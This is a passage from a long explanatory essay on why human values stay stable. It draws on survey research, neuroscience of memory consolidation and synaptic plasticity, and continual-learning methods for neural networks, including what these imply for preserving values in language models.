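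That 9% understates how much people change over a lifetime. If someone became more religious at 45 and joined a panel at 50, the method would count her greater religiosity as a lasting difference between her and other people. The share attributed to change on the same question also tended to rise when researchers followed people for longer. In the American survey, graduates changed less than non-graduates on more than 80% of questions. Many people's views may therefore settle in college, as they seem to have done at Bennington, though people with settled views may also be more likely to finish a degree.

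All these studies found that adults seldom make large, lasting changes under ordinary conditions. We would expect the same if people stayed open to change for life, provided ordinary conditions are stable. The panel studies are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that adults keep revising their outlook in response to everyday events than against lifelong openness.

### Age, period and cohort

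Suppose a survey in 2020 finds that people aged 50 rate tradition two points higher than people aged 30. The older group might have come to value it more as they aged (an age effect), or they might always have valued it more because they grew up in a different time (a cohort effect). Following the same people for twenty years doesn't isolate the age effect, because the world changes while they age. An economic crisis, for example, could lead everyone to value tradition more, which would be a period effect.

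More data can't fully separate these effects, because age always equals the current year minus the year of birth. Suppose a group born in 1970 gave tradition an average rating of 3 in 2000 and 5 in 2020, while a group born in 1990 gave it an average of 3 in 2020. One explanation is that ageing alone raises the rating, by 0.1 points a year. Another is that ageing has no effect, changing times raise everyone's rating by 0.1 points a year, and each later birth year lowers the starting point by 0.1. Both explanations fit all three averages exactly. More generally, researchers can add any amount to the yearly effect of age without changing the predictions, as long as they subtract the same amount from the yearly effect of period and add it to the effect of each birth year.

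This ambiguity affects only straight-line trends. If values change quickly until 35 and then level off in generation after generation, the leveling off is evidence of an age effect. But Smallenbroek and colleagues studied people born within about a dozen years of one another, who all went through the 2008 financial crisis in their thirties or early forties. The slowdown the researchers found at around forty may therefore be related to the crisis.

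Experiments run at a single time avoid period effects but not cohort effects. A sixty-year-old in 1996 had grown up in different conditions from a twenty-year-old and had probably spent less time in education. In 1952, 18% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had completed at least a year of college, compared with 45% in 1993. Visser and Krosnick adjusted for education, sex and race but couldn't adjust for every other difference between generations. The three-survey test has a similar weakness, since the people under 30 in 2006–2014 may belong to an unusually changeable generation.

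### An adult in a wholly new environment

The accounts make different predictions about someone whose surroundings change completely. For example, three ambitious women aged 20, 50 and 75 might move from Porto to a remote cooperative where everyone earns the same and nobody gets promoted.

The impressionable-years account predicts that the 20-year-old will come to care less about achievement and will still care less about it decades later, wherever she lives. It predicts that the 50-year-old will learn the rules and may talk less about ambition for a while, but that her priorities will drift back towards their old order even if she stays. Lifelong openness predicts that the 50-year-old will change as much as the 20-year-old, and that the change will last as long as she lives there. The life-stages hypothesis makes the same predictions as the impressionable-years account for these two women,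 but predicts that the 75-year-old will change more than the 50-year-old.

Surveying the fifty-year-old several times while she was still at the cooperative would be more informative than observing her after a return to Porto. If she became ambitious again in Porto, she might be going back to a settled baseline or adapting to the city a second time. The speed of the change would give some indication, since a settled baseline should return quickly, while new learning would probably take longer.

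Hardly anyone moves at random, and people who choose such a place may already care less about achievement. The real nurse's move doesn't settle the question either. She was past thirty when she left Porto, so the impressionable-years account predicts that her values would survive. But her job in Rotterdam suited the values she already had, so she might have kept them even if her values had stayed open to change all her life.

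## The view that consolidation and replay protect old learning

Even if the nurse's values had become hard to change by thirty, something must have kept twenty years of later learning from damaging them. One proposal is that the brain first puts a new memory in a temporary store, then gradually adds it to the networks that hold general knowledge, mixing it with older material. Most of the evidence comes from rats in mazes and people with amnesia, so it concerns places, facts and skills.

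### From a fragile memory to a lasting one

Consolidation is the set of processes that turn a new, fragile memory into a lasting one. Cellular consolidation stabilises the synapses that an experience has changed. When many signals reach a cell at almost the same moment, the synapses that carried them grow stronger. In the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, this strengthening can last for days or weeks. Drugs that block it stop rats from learning new places but don't remove what the rats learned earlier.

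Systems consolidation is slower and involves whole regions of the brain. A memory that at first depends on the hippocampus comes to depend on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that supports perception, language and general knowledge. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reviews the evidence for this shift. The best-known case is H.M., a patient who lost large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue in an operation. Afterwards he could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the surgery. His older memories and his intelligence seemed intact. In some severe cases of this kind, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

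Experiments on animals count against the idea that older memories survive simply because the brain makes two copies of everything and the copy in the hippocampus fades first. In one, rats received electric shocks in a chamber. If surgeons damaged the hippocampus within a day of the shocks, the rats showed no sign of remembering that the chamber was dangerous. Rats that had the same operation weeks later remembered much better, although their memories were older. Fading can't improve a memory, so something else must have changed during those weeks.

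### Complementary learning systems

McClelland and his colleagues explain the change with their theory of complementary learning systems, which is influential but not universally accepted. Suppose that on the nurse's first day in the warehouse, a supervisor shows her the bay for damaged goods. The sight of the bay and the supervisor's words produce a pattern of activity across her neocortex. The synapses there change slightly, but not enough to store the episode. A compressed version of the pattern reaches the hippocampus, where a small group of cells responds to this particular combination. The synapses among those cells change a lot.

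The next morning, the sight of the bay reactivates part of that pattern. The strengthened synapses fill in the rest, and return connections restore the whole pattern in the neocortex, so she remembers the instruction. This can also happen when she thinks about work on the tram or while she sleeps. Each time, the neocortex changes a little more, until it can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

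The two systems need to learn at different speeds because they store things differently. The hippocampus stores even similar events in separate groups of cells, so storing one hardly disturbs another, but this separation also obscures what the events have in common. The neocortex stores similar things in overlapping patterns, which lets a person apply what she knows about robins to a sparrow. Because of this overlap, a change made for one bird also affects the others.

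McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a small artificial network. They first trained it on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly, going through the whole set 500 times. The network learned to tell plants from animals first, and later trees from flowers and birds from fish. They then trained it on the single fact that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the older material, and it gave sensible answers about what a sparrow has and can do.

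They then tried two ways of teaching the trained network that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it also began to answer that all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, could swim and couldn't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish swim, but its answers about other birds got much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the original set, the network learned about penguins more slowly and retained nearly all of its earlier learning.

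The network made adjustments at the same rate in both cases, so slow learning alone can't explain the difference. A simple learning rule from the same paper shows why. It makes a connection track a running average of experience:

new weight = old weight + ε × (value in the current experience − old weight)

Here ε is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After *n* new experiences, (1 − ε)ⁿ of the original weight remains. If ε is 0.5, ten experiences leave about 0.1% of it. If ε is 0.01, ten experiences leave 90%, but 500 leave less than 1%. A low rate therefore protects old learning from a brief run of unusual experience but only delays the loss if the run continues. If old and new experiences alternate, the weight settles near their average. A network with many weights can often find a setting that suits both better than an average would, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did when it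 learned its two word lists together.

On this theory, the hippocampus holds new material long enough for the brain to mix it with the old. Memories in the hippocampus fade while the neocortex is still learning from them, so the neocortex tends to keep what many episodes share and lose details peculiar to one.

### Replay in sleeping animals

The mixing requires the brain to reactivate earlier experience, a process researchers call replay. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) looked for it in three rats, recording 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time. Many were place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Two of the rats searched a box for scattered food and one ran along an X-shaped track, and all three slept before and after. Pairs of cells that had fired together because their spots overlapped were more likely to fire together in the later sleep than in the earlier one. Pairs with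 separate spots showed no increase. The effect was strongest during ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, and it fell to about a third of its initial size in roughly 12 minutes.

Later recordings show that reactivation can last for hours after a rat explores somewhere new. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* describes seven sessions in which researchers kept rats awake after the animals explored a maze. Reactivation was almost absent in four sessions and faded unusually fast in the other three. The evidence in people is less direct. The review *Sleep smart* describes brain scans in which areas active during learning became active in similar patterns during later sleep, but such scans can't pick out individual cells.

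Researchers have interrupted this activity to test whether memory depends on it. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) trained rats each day to find food in the same three arms of a maze, then let them sleep or rest for an hour. During that hour, electrical stimulation cut off ripples as they occurred in one group, while a control group received stimulation outside ripples. The rats with interrupted ripples did worse at the task. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010), each rat learned two mazes and took longer to learn the one where training was followed by ripple disruption.

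Results from waking animals are less consistent. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) trained rabbits to blink in response to a signal. They found that the rabbits learned especially poorly if a bright light came on just after their ripples. But *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* reports that rats remembered rewarded places just as well when stimulation interrupted their waking ripples.

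These experiments show that activity during ripples, at least in rest or sleep after training, helps rats keep what they have just learned. They don't show that replay itself helps, because the stimulation also interrupts everything else the hippocampus is doing at that moment. The review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* makes this objection and adds that nobody had yet shown that replay moves memories into the neocortex. Shipley, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted hippocampal replay is associated with reduced offline map stabilisation*, found that mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's disease had disturbed replay, less stable place cells and poor memory, but the disease could have caused all three.

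The experiments leave a larger gap for anyone interested in lasting values. They tested whether animals kept new learning, but the theory also predicts that new learning will damage old learning if the two aren't mixed. McClelland and colleagues cite some evidence for this from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich. He found that practising one highly repetitive movement made cells in the relevant area of the sensory cortex respond less distinctly, and control of the limb broke down. Practising a varied set of exercises could restore control in both monkeys and people. This is similar to the penguin result and comes from living brains, but it concerns movement rather than values.

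### Sleep in artificial networks

Simulations can test directly whether old learning is protected, because researchers can measure everything a network has learned at each stage. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, trained networks to recognise ten kinds of image, two kinds at a time. After each pair, they paused ordinary training for a phase modelled on sleep. They fed the network random dots, which were more frequent wherever earlier images had tended to be bright, and let the activity spread. The program strengthened the connection between two units when the second fired after the first, and weakened it when the second fired without the first.

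The network received no old images during this phase. The random input still tended to activate units involved in earlier learning, because traces of that learning remained in the weights. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly after all five pairs.

| Images | Pairs in sequence | Sequence with sleep | Sequence with 0.75% of old images | Sleep and old images | All pairs together |
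|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 48 | 80 | 86 | 98 |
| Clothing | 20 | 42 | 55 | 68 | 88 |
| Small colour photographs | 19 | 45 | 39 | 58 | 72 |

A score near 20% means the network recognised little beyond the last pair. The sleep phase more than doubled the score, which suggests that some of what looked like complete forgetting was a failure to use information the network still had. But on two of the three sets, keeping less than 1% of the old images and mixing them into new training worked better than sleep.

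Sleep also weakened newer learning in a harder test with photographs of birds, where the network learned half the species and then the other half. Without sleep, it scored 5% on the first half and 95% on the second. With sleep, it scored 63% and 45%. The average rose only from about 50% to 54%, so in this case the loss on the second half offset most of the gain on the first.

Other designs have networks generate imitations of old examples and train on those. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, report that this can prevent catastrophic forgetting on simple problems. Google's Nested Learning borrows the idea of learning at different speeds. Its fast layers take in new information immediately, while its slow layers hold steady. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told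 the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

### New learning that fits old knowledge

The original theory implied that new knowledge needs a long time to settle in the neocortex, perhaps years in people. Experiments by Tse and colleagues showed that settling can sometimes take only two days. Their rats spent weeks learning that each of six flavours signalled food at a different place in an arena. They then learned two new flavour-place pairs from a single exposure to each. When surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Rats that met new pairs in an unfamiliar arena didn't learn them this fast.

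Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, revised the theory in response. They describe simulations with the same kind of network that had learned about penguins. The network could quickly learn about a new bird that flew without damaging what it already knew, but it still needed slow, mixed training to learn about a new bird that swam and didn't fly. So the neocortex has to learn slowly only when new material conflicts with what it already knows.

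Newer work suggests that rest still matters when learning is fast. Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, taught rats six flavour-place pairs over six to eight weeks, then replaced three or all six. The rats mostly performed at chance in the first session with the new pairs, but after sleep or rest, they did well from the start of the next session. They learned the new pairs in about one session, compared with 16 for the originals. This advantage disappeared when stimulation disrupted ripples during the rest period.

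If values work similarly, a person would quickly absorb experiences that fit their outlook and more slowly absorb those that conflict with it, which would help keep the outlook stable. But this would give little protection against a series of small changes. Suppose the nurse's firm lets her skip the count for one trusted supplier, then for regular suppliers, then for everyone on busy days. Each step fits fairly well with the one before, so she might accept all of them quickly, although she would have resisted the last one if it had come first.

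### What replay would have to do to maintain a value

The penguin simulation suggests how replay could protect a value. Suppose the nurse sees colleagues sign for deliveries they haven't counted every day, with no ill effects. This might weaken her general belief that checking matters if she learned from it alone. But if her brain mixed it with memories of a patient harmed by a miscounted dose, she could learn it as an exception, something people get away with in this warehouse, and keep her priorities.

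For this to happen, the value would have to depend partly on connections that new experience could otherwise change, and the brain would have to replay the experiences that support it. Kumaran and colleagues say it is still unknown which older memories the brain mixes with new ones. If it uses only recent memories still in the hippocampus, it would soon stop replaying a lesson from the nurse's training. Replay of the lesson could continue for longer if new events reactivated related old memories, or if the neocortex could produce suitable patterns from its general knowledge. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* proposes something like the last possibility, with the brain replaying typical examples of a category instead of exact episodes. That would suit a value, which is more general than any one occasion, but the proposal concerns categories of objects.

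Replay would also have to include what was good or bad about an event, as well as what happened. There is some evidence of this in rats. *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information* reports that during sleep, hippocampal cells that had responded to places became active again just before reward-related cells in the ventral striatum. According to the paper, a causal role in consolidation remains unproven, and remembering where food was is very different from caring about honesty.

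The time scales don't match either, since researchers have recorded replay for minutes or hours after an experience, while values last for decades. H.M.'s older memories seemed to survive without most of his hippocampus, so replay from there may not be necessary to keep knowledge that has already been consolidated. But he also learned very little that could have interfered with it. In a healthy person, daily life may provide much of the practice of old learning that the theory says must be mixed with the new. The nurse counts deliveries every working day, which gives her fresh examples of careful checking whether or not her brain replays any old ones.

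Even if replay does maintain values, it may preserve bad ones as well as good ones. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the brain gives extra weight to surprising, rewarding or frightening events, so that rare but important ones aren't lost among ordinary ones. A child who has met many friendly dogs should still learn from one that attacks. They suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder this process runs out of control, and repeated reactivation turns a single terrible event into a dominant memory. Replay could presumably distort values in the same way. Someone who relives one betrayal every night may come to trust people less, despite years of decent treatment, and someone who keeps savouring a successful fraud may become more willing to try another. Recall might also make a memory temporarily open to change, so frequent replay could alter it as well as strengthen it. AI developers rely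 on a similar process when they mix old examples of safe behaviour into new training, and this would also preserve any mistakes in those examples.

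## The view that important synapses become harder to change

The brain could also protect old learning, even without replay, if the synapses behind it become harder to change while others stay flexible. The nurse could then have learned Dutch with one set of synapses while those behind her caution hardly changed. The evidence comes from slices of animal brain, mathematical models and artificial networks, and none of it deals with values.

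### Metaplasticity

A synapse's history affects both how strong it is and how easily it changes. Neuroscientists call the second effect metaplasticity, and Abraham and Bear (1996) reviewed the early evidence for it in *Metaplasticity*. They point out that it need not show in a synapse's present strength, so two synapses can pass on signals equally well and still respond differently to the next experience.

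Researchers demonstrate this by stimulating a slice of hippocampus weakly and then, after a delay, strongly enough that its synapses would normally strengthen. *Models of Metaplasticity* (Yger and Gilson, 2015) describes one such study in which the weak stimulation reduced the later strengthening, an effect that lasted more than an hour. In other studies, earlier activity made synapses easier to weaken for at least two hours. Earlier activity therefore affected how synapses changed later, but in these experiments it did nearly the opposite of protecting them.

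### A threshold that moves with activity

The best-known rule of this kind is the BCM rule, which Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed in 1982 to explain how cells in the visual cortex come to respond to some sights and not others. They needed to fix a problem in the older idea that a synapse strengthens whenever the cells on both sides are active together. A stronger synapse makes the receiving cell more active, which strengthens the synapse further, and nothing stops the process.

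Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout (2017), in *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule*, use this version:

τ_w × (rate of change of *w*) = *x* × *v* × (*v* − θ)

τ_θ × (rate of change of θ) = *v*² − θ

Here *w* is the strength of one synapse and *x* is the activity arriving at it. The receiving cell's response, *v*, is the sum of all its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse. The threshold θ determines whether active synapses strengthen or weaken. The larger the constants τ_w and τ_θ are, the more slowly the strengths and the threshold change, respectively.

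Suppose *x* is 1 and *v* is 3. If the cell has been busy and θ is 4, the right-hand side of the first equation is 1 × 3 × (3 − 4) = −3, so the synapse weakens. If the cell has been quiet and θ has fallen to 2, the same input gives +3 and the synapse strengthens. Experiments on mice fit this. When researchers close the eye that normally dominates the visual cortex, the response to that eye falls by about half in three days. Over the next several days, the response to the open eye doubles, although that eye's view hasn't changed.

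The rule keeps a cell's activity within bounds, but it can't single out a synapse that carries an old memory, because all the synapses on a cell share one threshold. The threshold also has to adjust quickly enough to keep up with changes in the synapses. In simulations by Udeigwe and colleagues, a cell learned to respond to one of two inputs when the threshold's time constant (τ_θ) was a quarter of the synapses' (τ_w). When τ_θ was 2.5 times τ_w, the cell's responses oscillated and it no longer distinguished the inputs. Yger and Gilson estimate that ordinary synaptic changes take about ten minutes, while rebalancing a cell's activity takes about a day. A threshold that slow would stabilise the cell poorly, though the experiments with weak stimulation suggest that some regulation works faster.

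### Why simple synapses forget quickly

Protecting particular memories proved surprisingly hard. Fusi (2017), in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*, recalls an attempt around 1990 to build a memory network in an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so fast that the chip could store almost nothing. Earlier models had avoided this problem only by letting synapses grow stronger without limit, which is impossible in a physical device.

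Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, worked out how bad the problem is. Suppose a synapse is either weak or strong, and each time activity could switch it, it switches with probability *q*. Storing a memory switches some of the *N* synapses involved, and later experience gradually scrambles them. The strength of the remaining trace, compared with random fluctuations in the same synapses, is roughly:

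trace ÷ noise = *q* × √*N* × e^(−*qrt*)

Here *t* is the time since storage and *r* is how often each synapse gets a chance to switch. Fusi and colleagues put *r* at about once every five seconds. The memory is lost when the ratio falls to 1. With a million synapses that switch at every chance (*q* = 1), the trace starts at 1,000 times the noise but lasts only about 35 seconds. With a thousand times as many synapses, it still lasts less than a minute.

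Making the synapses less likely to switch helps memories last longer, but it also makes them weaker at the start. The best *q* for a million synapses is about 1 in 370. The memory then lasts about half an hour, but its signal starts at only 2.7 times the noise, so even a fresh memory would be faint. Real memories usually start vivid and then fade.

### The cascade model

Fusi and colleagues' solution was to let each synapse's history affect how easily it changes. In their cascade model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of states that differ in how easily the synapse switches to the other strength. The table shows a version with five states. An opposing event would weaken a strong synapse or strengthen a weak one, and a matching event pushes the synapse towards the strength it already has.

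| State | Chance that an opposing event switches the synapse | Chance that a matching event moves it one state deeper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/8 | none (deepest state) |

If a weak synapse in state 1 receives a strengthening event, it moves to state 1 of the strong series. A second strengthening event can't make it any stronger but moves it to state 2, and a third has an even chance of moving it to state 3. Once it is in state 3, a weakening event has only a one in four chance of making it weak. If that happens, it returns to state 1 of the weak series, where it is fully changeable again.

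At any moment, some synapses are in shallow states and store new memories quickly, while others are in deep states and retain old ones. The next table compares a million cascade synapses with the simple kinds. Its last row uses a formula that Fusi and colleagues fitted to their results, with 12 states for each strength.

| Type of synapse | Initial trace ÷ noise | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, switches at every chance | 1,000 | 35 seconds |
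| Simple, switches once in 370 chances | 2.7 | 31 minutes |
| Cascade | 200 | 1.6 hours |

Fusi and colleagues give longer lifetimes of about 14 hours for a million synapses and almost 60 days for a billion. But those figures show only how lifetime grows with the number of synapses, and leave out a constant in the fitted formula. With the constant, a billion synapses hold a memory for about four days.

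Four days is still far short of the decades that values last, but the model deals with unremarkable events that happen once. Fusi and colleagues suggest ways some memories could last much longer. In a frightening or very rewarding moment, a chemical signal in the brain might raise a synapse's chance of moving deeper to nearly 1, so that many synapses became resistant to change almost at once. Repetition would have a similar effect more slowly, because each matching event is another chance to move deeper, and the nurse has had thousands of occasions to count something carefully.

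The model might also explain why people become harder to change with age. If synapses start life in shallow states and gradually move deeper, a young brain would learn easily but keep little, and an older one would do the reverse. Fusi and colleagues calculate that the rate of this shift would be inversely proportional to age, so as much of it would happen between 10 and 20 as between 30 and 60. This pattern resembles the gradual loss of openness in the increasing-persistence hypothesis more than the sharp drop after youth that Krosnick and Alwin found. But the calculation concerns synapses in a model, and nobody has linked it to surveys of attitudes or values.

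A related model, from *Optimal structure of metaplasticity for adaptive learning*, suggests that some of this resistance could be reversible. In the model, a long run of consistent results moves synapses into states where feedback no longer changes their strength, so behaviour becomes less adaptable. When rewards start to vary, most synapses return to changeable states. If values worked this way, a fifty-year-old's values would be hard to change partly because her life had been steady, and a sufficiently unfamiliar environment would make them easier to change again. This would fit the lifelong-openness account, although the model covers only learning from rewards.

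In both models, a synapse becomes resistant to change because its recent history has been consistent, whether or not it is important. If the nurse had spent twenty years signing for deliveries without counting them, the same process would have protected that habit. To protect a synapse because it supports something she cares about, the brain would also need a signal of what matters. The chemical signal that Fusi and colleagues propose might serve this purpose for dramatic events, but many values presumably develop without such events.

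### A chain of beakers

In the cascade model, a single switch erases a synapse's accumulated resistance. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, designed a model synapse that keeps a record of its past even after its strength has changed. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's current strength, so adding liquid strengthens the synapse and removing it weakens the synapse. The other beakers represent slower chemical processes that don't affect signals directly.

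After a strengthening event, the extra liquid slowly spreads along the row. When the first beaker later drops below its neighbours, liquid flows back into it. With 31 identical beakers the memory fades slowly, but a synapse is unlikely to have so many separate processes. Benna and Fusi therefore merged them into five, each twice as large as the one before. The liquid then spread too fast, so they also made each tube half as wide as the last, which restored the slow fading. In this design, a trace four times as old is half as strong, compared with about a third as strong in the cascade model.

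The slower fading makes a big difference in a large brain. By Fusi's approximate figures, having a hundred times as many synapses would make memories last about ten times as long in the cascade model and nearly a hundred times as long in the beaker model. Benna and Fusi estimate that the gain in capacity could approach a factor of ten million in a brain with about 100 trillion synapses. New memories in the beaker model start out about as strong as in earlier models.

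Benna and Fusi also simulated how a synapse's history affects later change. One synapse went through five strengthening events and then one weakening event, and it stayed weakened. Another went through fifty strengthening events and then two weakening events. This left it about as strong as the first, but it soon recovered because its slower beakers were still full. Benna and Fusi cite experiments by O'Connor and colleagues in which long series of strengthening events also made real synapses more resistant to weakening.

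This recovery resembles the settled-dispositions pattern that Kiley and Vaisey found in surveys, where people's answers moved away from a baseline and later returned to it. If something like the beaker model underlies values, the nurse could cut corners for a bad month and then drift back to her old standards without relearning them, though a bad decade could fill or drain even the slow beakers. The resemblance is only suggestive, since many other mechanisms would produce a return to baseline.

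The model requires a synapse to hold a setting for years, even though its molecules last only hours or days. Fusi describes one possible mechanism involving a protein called CaMKII. A typical synapse has between 5 and 30 copies of it, each either active or inactive, and each lasts about 30 hours. If every new copy takes on the state of the majority, the group can keep its setting long after the original molecules have gone. Fusi notes that the slowest processes might instead be spread across several brain areas and linked by replay, in which case the two kinds of protection would work together.

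Direct evidence for either model is limited. According to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), forgetting in experiments is typically fast at first and then increasingly slow, as these models predict. But Benna and Fusi warn that the exact curve varies a lot between experiments, probably because people rehearse their memories or have similar experiences again. Their model also assumes that memories are random and unrelated, and it performs much worse when strengthening and weakening events are out of balance.

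### Penalising changes to important weights

Engineers can give a network the signal that real synapses may lack, because they can calculate how much each weight matters to what the network has already learned. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). After a network has learned one task, the training program records its weights and estimates the importance of each. While the network learns the next task, the program adds a penalty to its loss (the error that training reduces):

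total loss = new loss + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × *F* × (*w* − *w**)²

Here *w* is a weight's current value and *w** is its value after training on the old task. *F* is the weight's importance, which the program estimates from how much small changes in the weight affect the network's answers on the old task. λ sets how strongly to protect old learning overall. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and more important weights have stiffer springs.

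Suppose a network has two weights. Its old learning is best at (1, 0), where the first weight has an importance of 4 and the second only 0.1. A new skill would be best at (0, 1), and its loss rises equally steeply in both directions, with a curvature of 1. The two losses are:

old loss = ½ × [4 × (*w*₁ − 1)² + 0.1 × *w*₂²]

skill loss = ½ × [*w*₁² + (*w*₂ − 1)²]

Without protection, training goes all the way to (0, 1), and the old loss rises from 0 to ½ × (4 + 0.1) = 2.05. With λ = 1, each weight stops where the pull of the new skill balances the pull of its spring. That point is an average of the old and new targets, weighted by importance and curvature:

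*w*₁ = (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80

*w*₂ = (0.1 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 + 1) = 0.91

The important weight has moved a fifth of the way, and the unimportant one nearly all the way. The table also shows the result of splitting the same total protection evenly, with an importance of 2.05 for each weight.

| Training | Final weights | Old loss | Skill loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new skill | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
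| No protection | (0, 1) | 2.05 | 0 |
| Equal protection | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Protection by importance | (0.80, 0.91) | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Protecting weights by importance gives better results than protecting them all equally, both on the old learning and on the new skill. But the network still learns the skill imperfectly, because the best value for the first weight differs between the two tasks, and no choice of λ removes that conflict. With λ = 10, the old loss falls to about 0.01, but the skill loss rises to 0.60.

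Developers who use such penalties don't have to keep the old training data, as they would if they mixed old examples into new training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) list this among the method's strengths in *Beyond Static Models*, their survey of continual learning for language models, though they consider replaying old data the most direct remedy for forgetting. Researchers have also begun to test such penalties on aligned language models.

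### What the penalty can miss

The program measures importance on past data, so it protects only the behavior that those data tested. Suppose a language model learned to be honest, but the examples used to measure importance include no case where lying would have helped it. The program would give near-zero importance to the weights that matter only in such cases, and later training could change them freely. People may have a similar problem. If the nurse's job never tempts her to lie, her brain gets little evidence that the synapses behind her honesty are worth protecting.

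Importance also depends on the values the weights had when the program measured it. In the worked example, the penalty matches the old loss exactly because the old loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss near the old weights, and it can become badly wrong after a long series of small changes.

A value may also not sit in a few identifiable weights. The standard penalty is calculated for each weight separately, so it can underestimate damage that many weights cause together. Suppose an old behaviour depends on the sum of 1,000 weights, and new training moves all of them by the same small amount. The true rise in the old loss is then 1,000 times the penalty's estimate. Nobody knows whether honesty depends on weights in this way in a language model, let alone on synapses in a person. But it affects so many kinds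 of decision that it seems more likely to be spread across many of them than confined to a few.

Finally, protection accumulates with each task. In the worked example, the second weight had an importance of only 0.1, so a new skill could move it 91% of the way to its target. If ten more tasks each add 1 to that importance, it becomes 10.1, and a new skill with the same pull would move the weight only 1 ÷ (1 + 10.1), or 9%, of the way. Developers can let old importance fade to keep the network flexible, but this gradually removes the protection from whatever the network learned first. If a model's values came from its original training, they would be among the first things to lose protection.

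The brain may not rely heavily on this kind of protection either. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that penalties on weight changes keep a network's internal responses to old tasks fairly steady. In many parts of the brain, by contrast, different cells gradually come to respond to the same familiar thing while behaviour stays the same. They argue that methods such as replay, which let the weights change and then correct any damage, are more compatible with this gradual turnover. Some synapses could still be well protected, since the turnover is much slower in some brain areas than in others.

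### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also become hard to change when nothing protects its old learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually got worse at learning new ones. This is the opposite of catastrophic forgetting, and a network can have both problems.

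Van der Veldt and colleagues discuss one explanation, that networks start with small random weights, which suit learning almost anything, and long training gradually moves them away from this starting point. Most remedies push the weights part of the way back. Weight decay steadily shrinks all the weights, "shrink and perturb" also adds random noise, and Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the network's less-used units to random values.

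These methods keep a network able to learn, but they don't prevent forgetting and could make it worse. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest combining them with replay, so that the network can relearn whatever the resets damage. They expect a combination with weight penalties to work less well, because the penalties would hold weights in place while the other methods pushed them to change.

Resetting less-used units could particularly endanger a model's values. A unit that helps a model refuse to deceive someone might be active only in rare situations, so a program that selects units by how often they are active could reset it as if it were spare capacity.

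## The view that people choose experiences that keep them as they are

The nurse may have few experiences that conflict with her values, so replay and resistant synapses may have little to protect those values from. She took a job that rewards careful counting, and her friends probably approve of it, so most days she relearns what she already believed. If so, her brain could stay quite changeable for twenty years while her values hardly changed. On this view, stability comes mainly from what a person learns from, and less from how the brain stores it. It depends on self-selection, which is a learner's influence, through its choices, on the experience it learns from.

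### How people end up in settings that suit them

In *How People Make Their Own Environments*, Scarr and McCartney (1983) proposed that genes shape people partly by steering their experience, and described three kinds of link between person and environment. The passive link comes from parents, who provide both genes and a home. Cautious parents may pass on a cautious temperament and also run a household where everyone saves. The evocative link comes from how other people respond. If colleagues bring the nurse their awkward deliveries because she is careful, she gets more practice at being careful. The active link, or niche picking, comes from people seeking out different environments. Small children have little say in where they live, so niche picking presumably matters more in adults.

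Employers also do some of the sorting. They prefer applicants who seem to fit, and people who fit badly tend to quit or lose their jobs. In *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood*, Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2003) studied how the resulting jobs then affect people. They proposed a "corresponsive principle", which holds that experience mostly strengthens the traits that led people to it.

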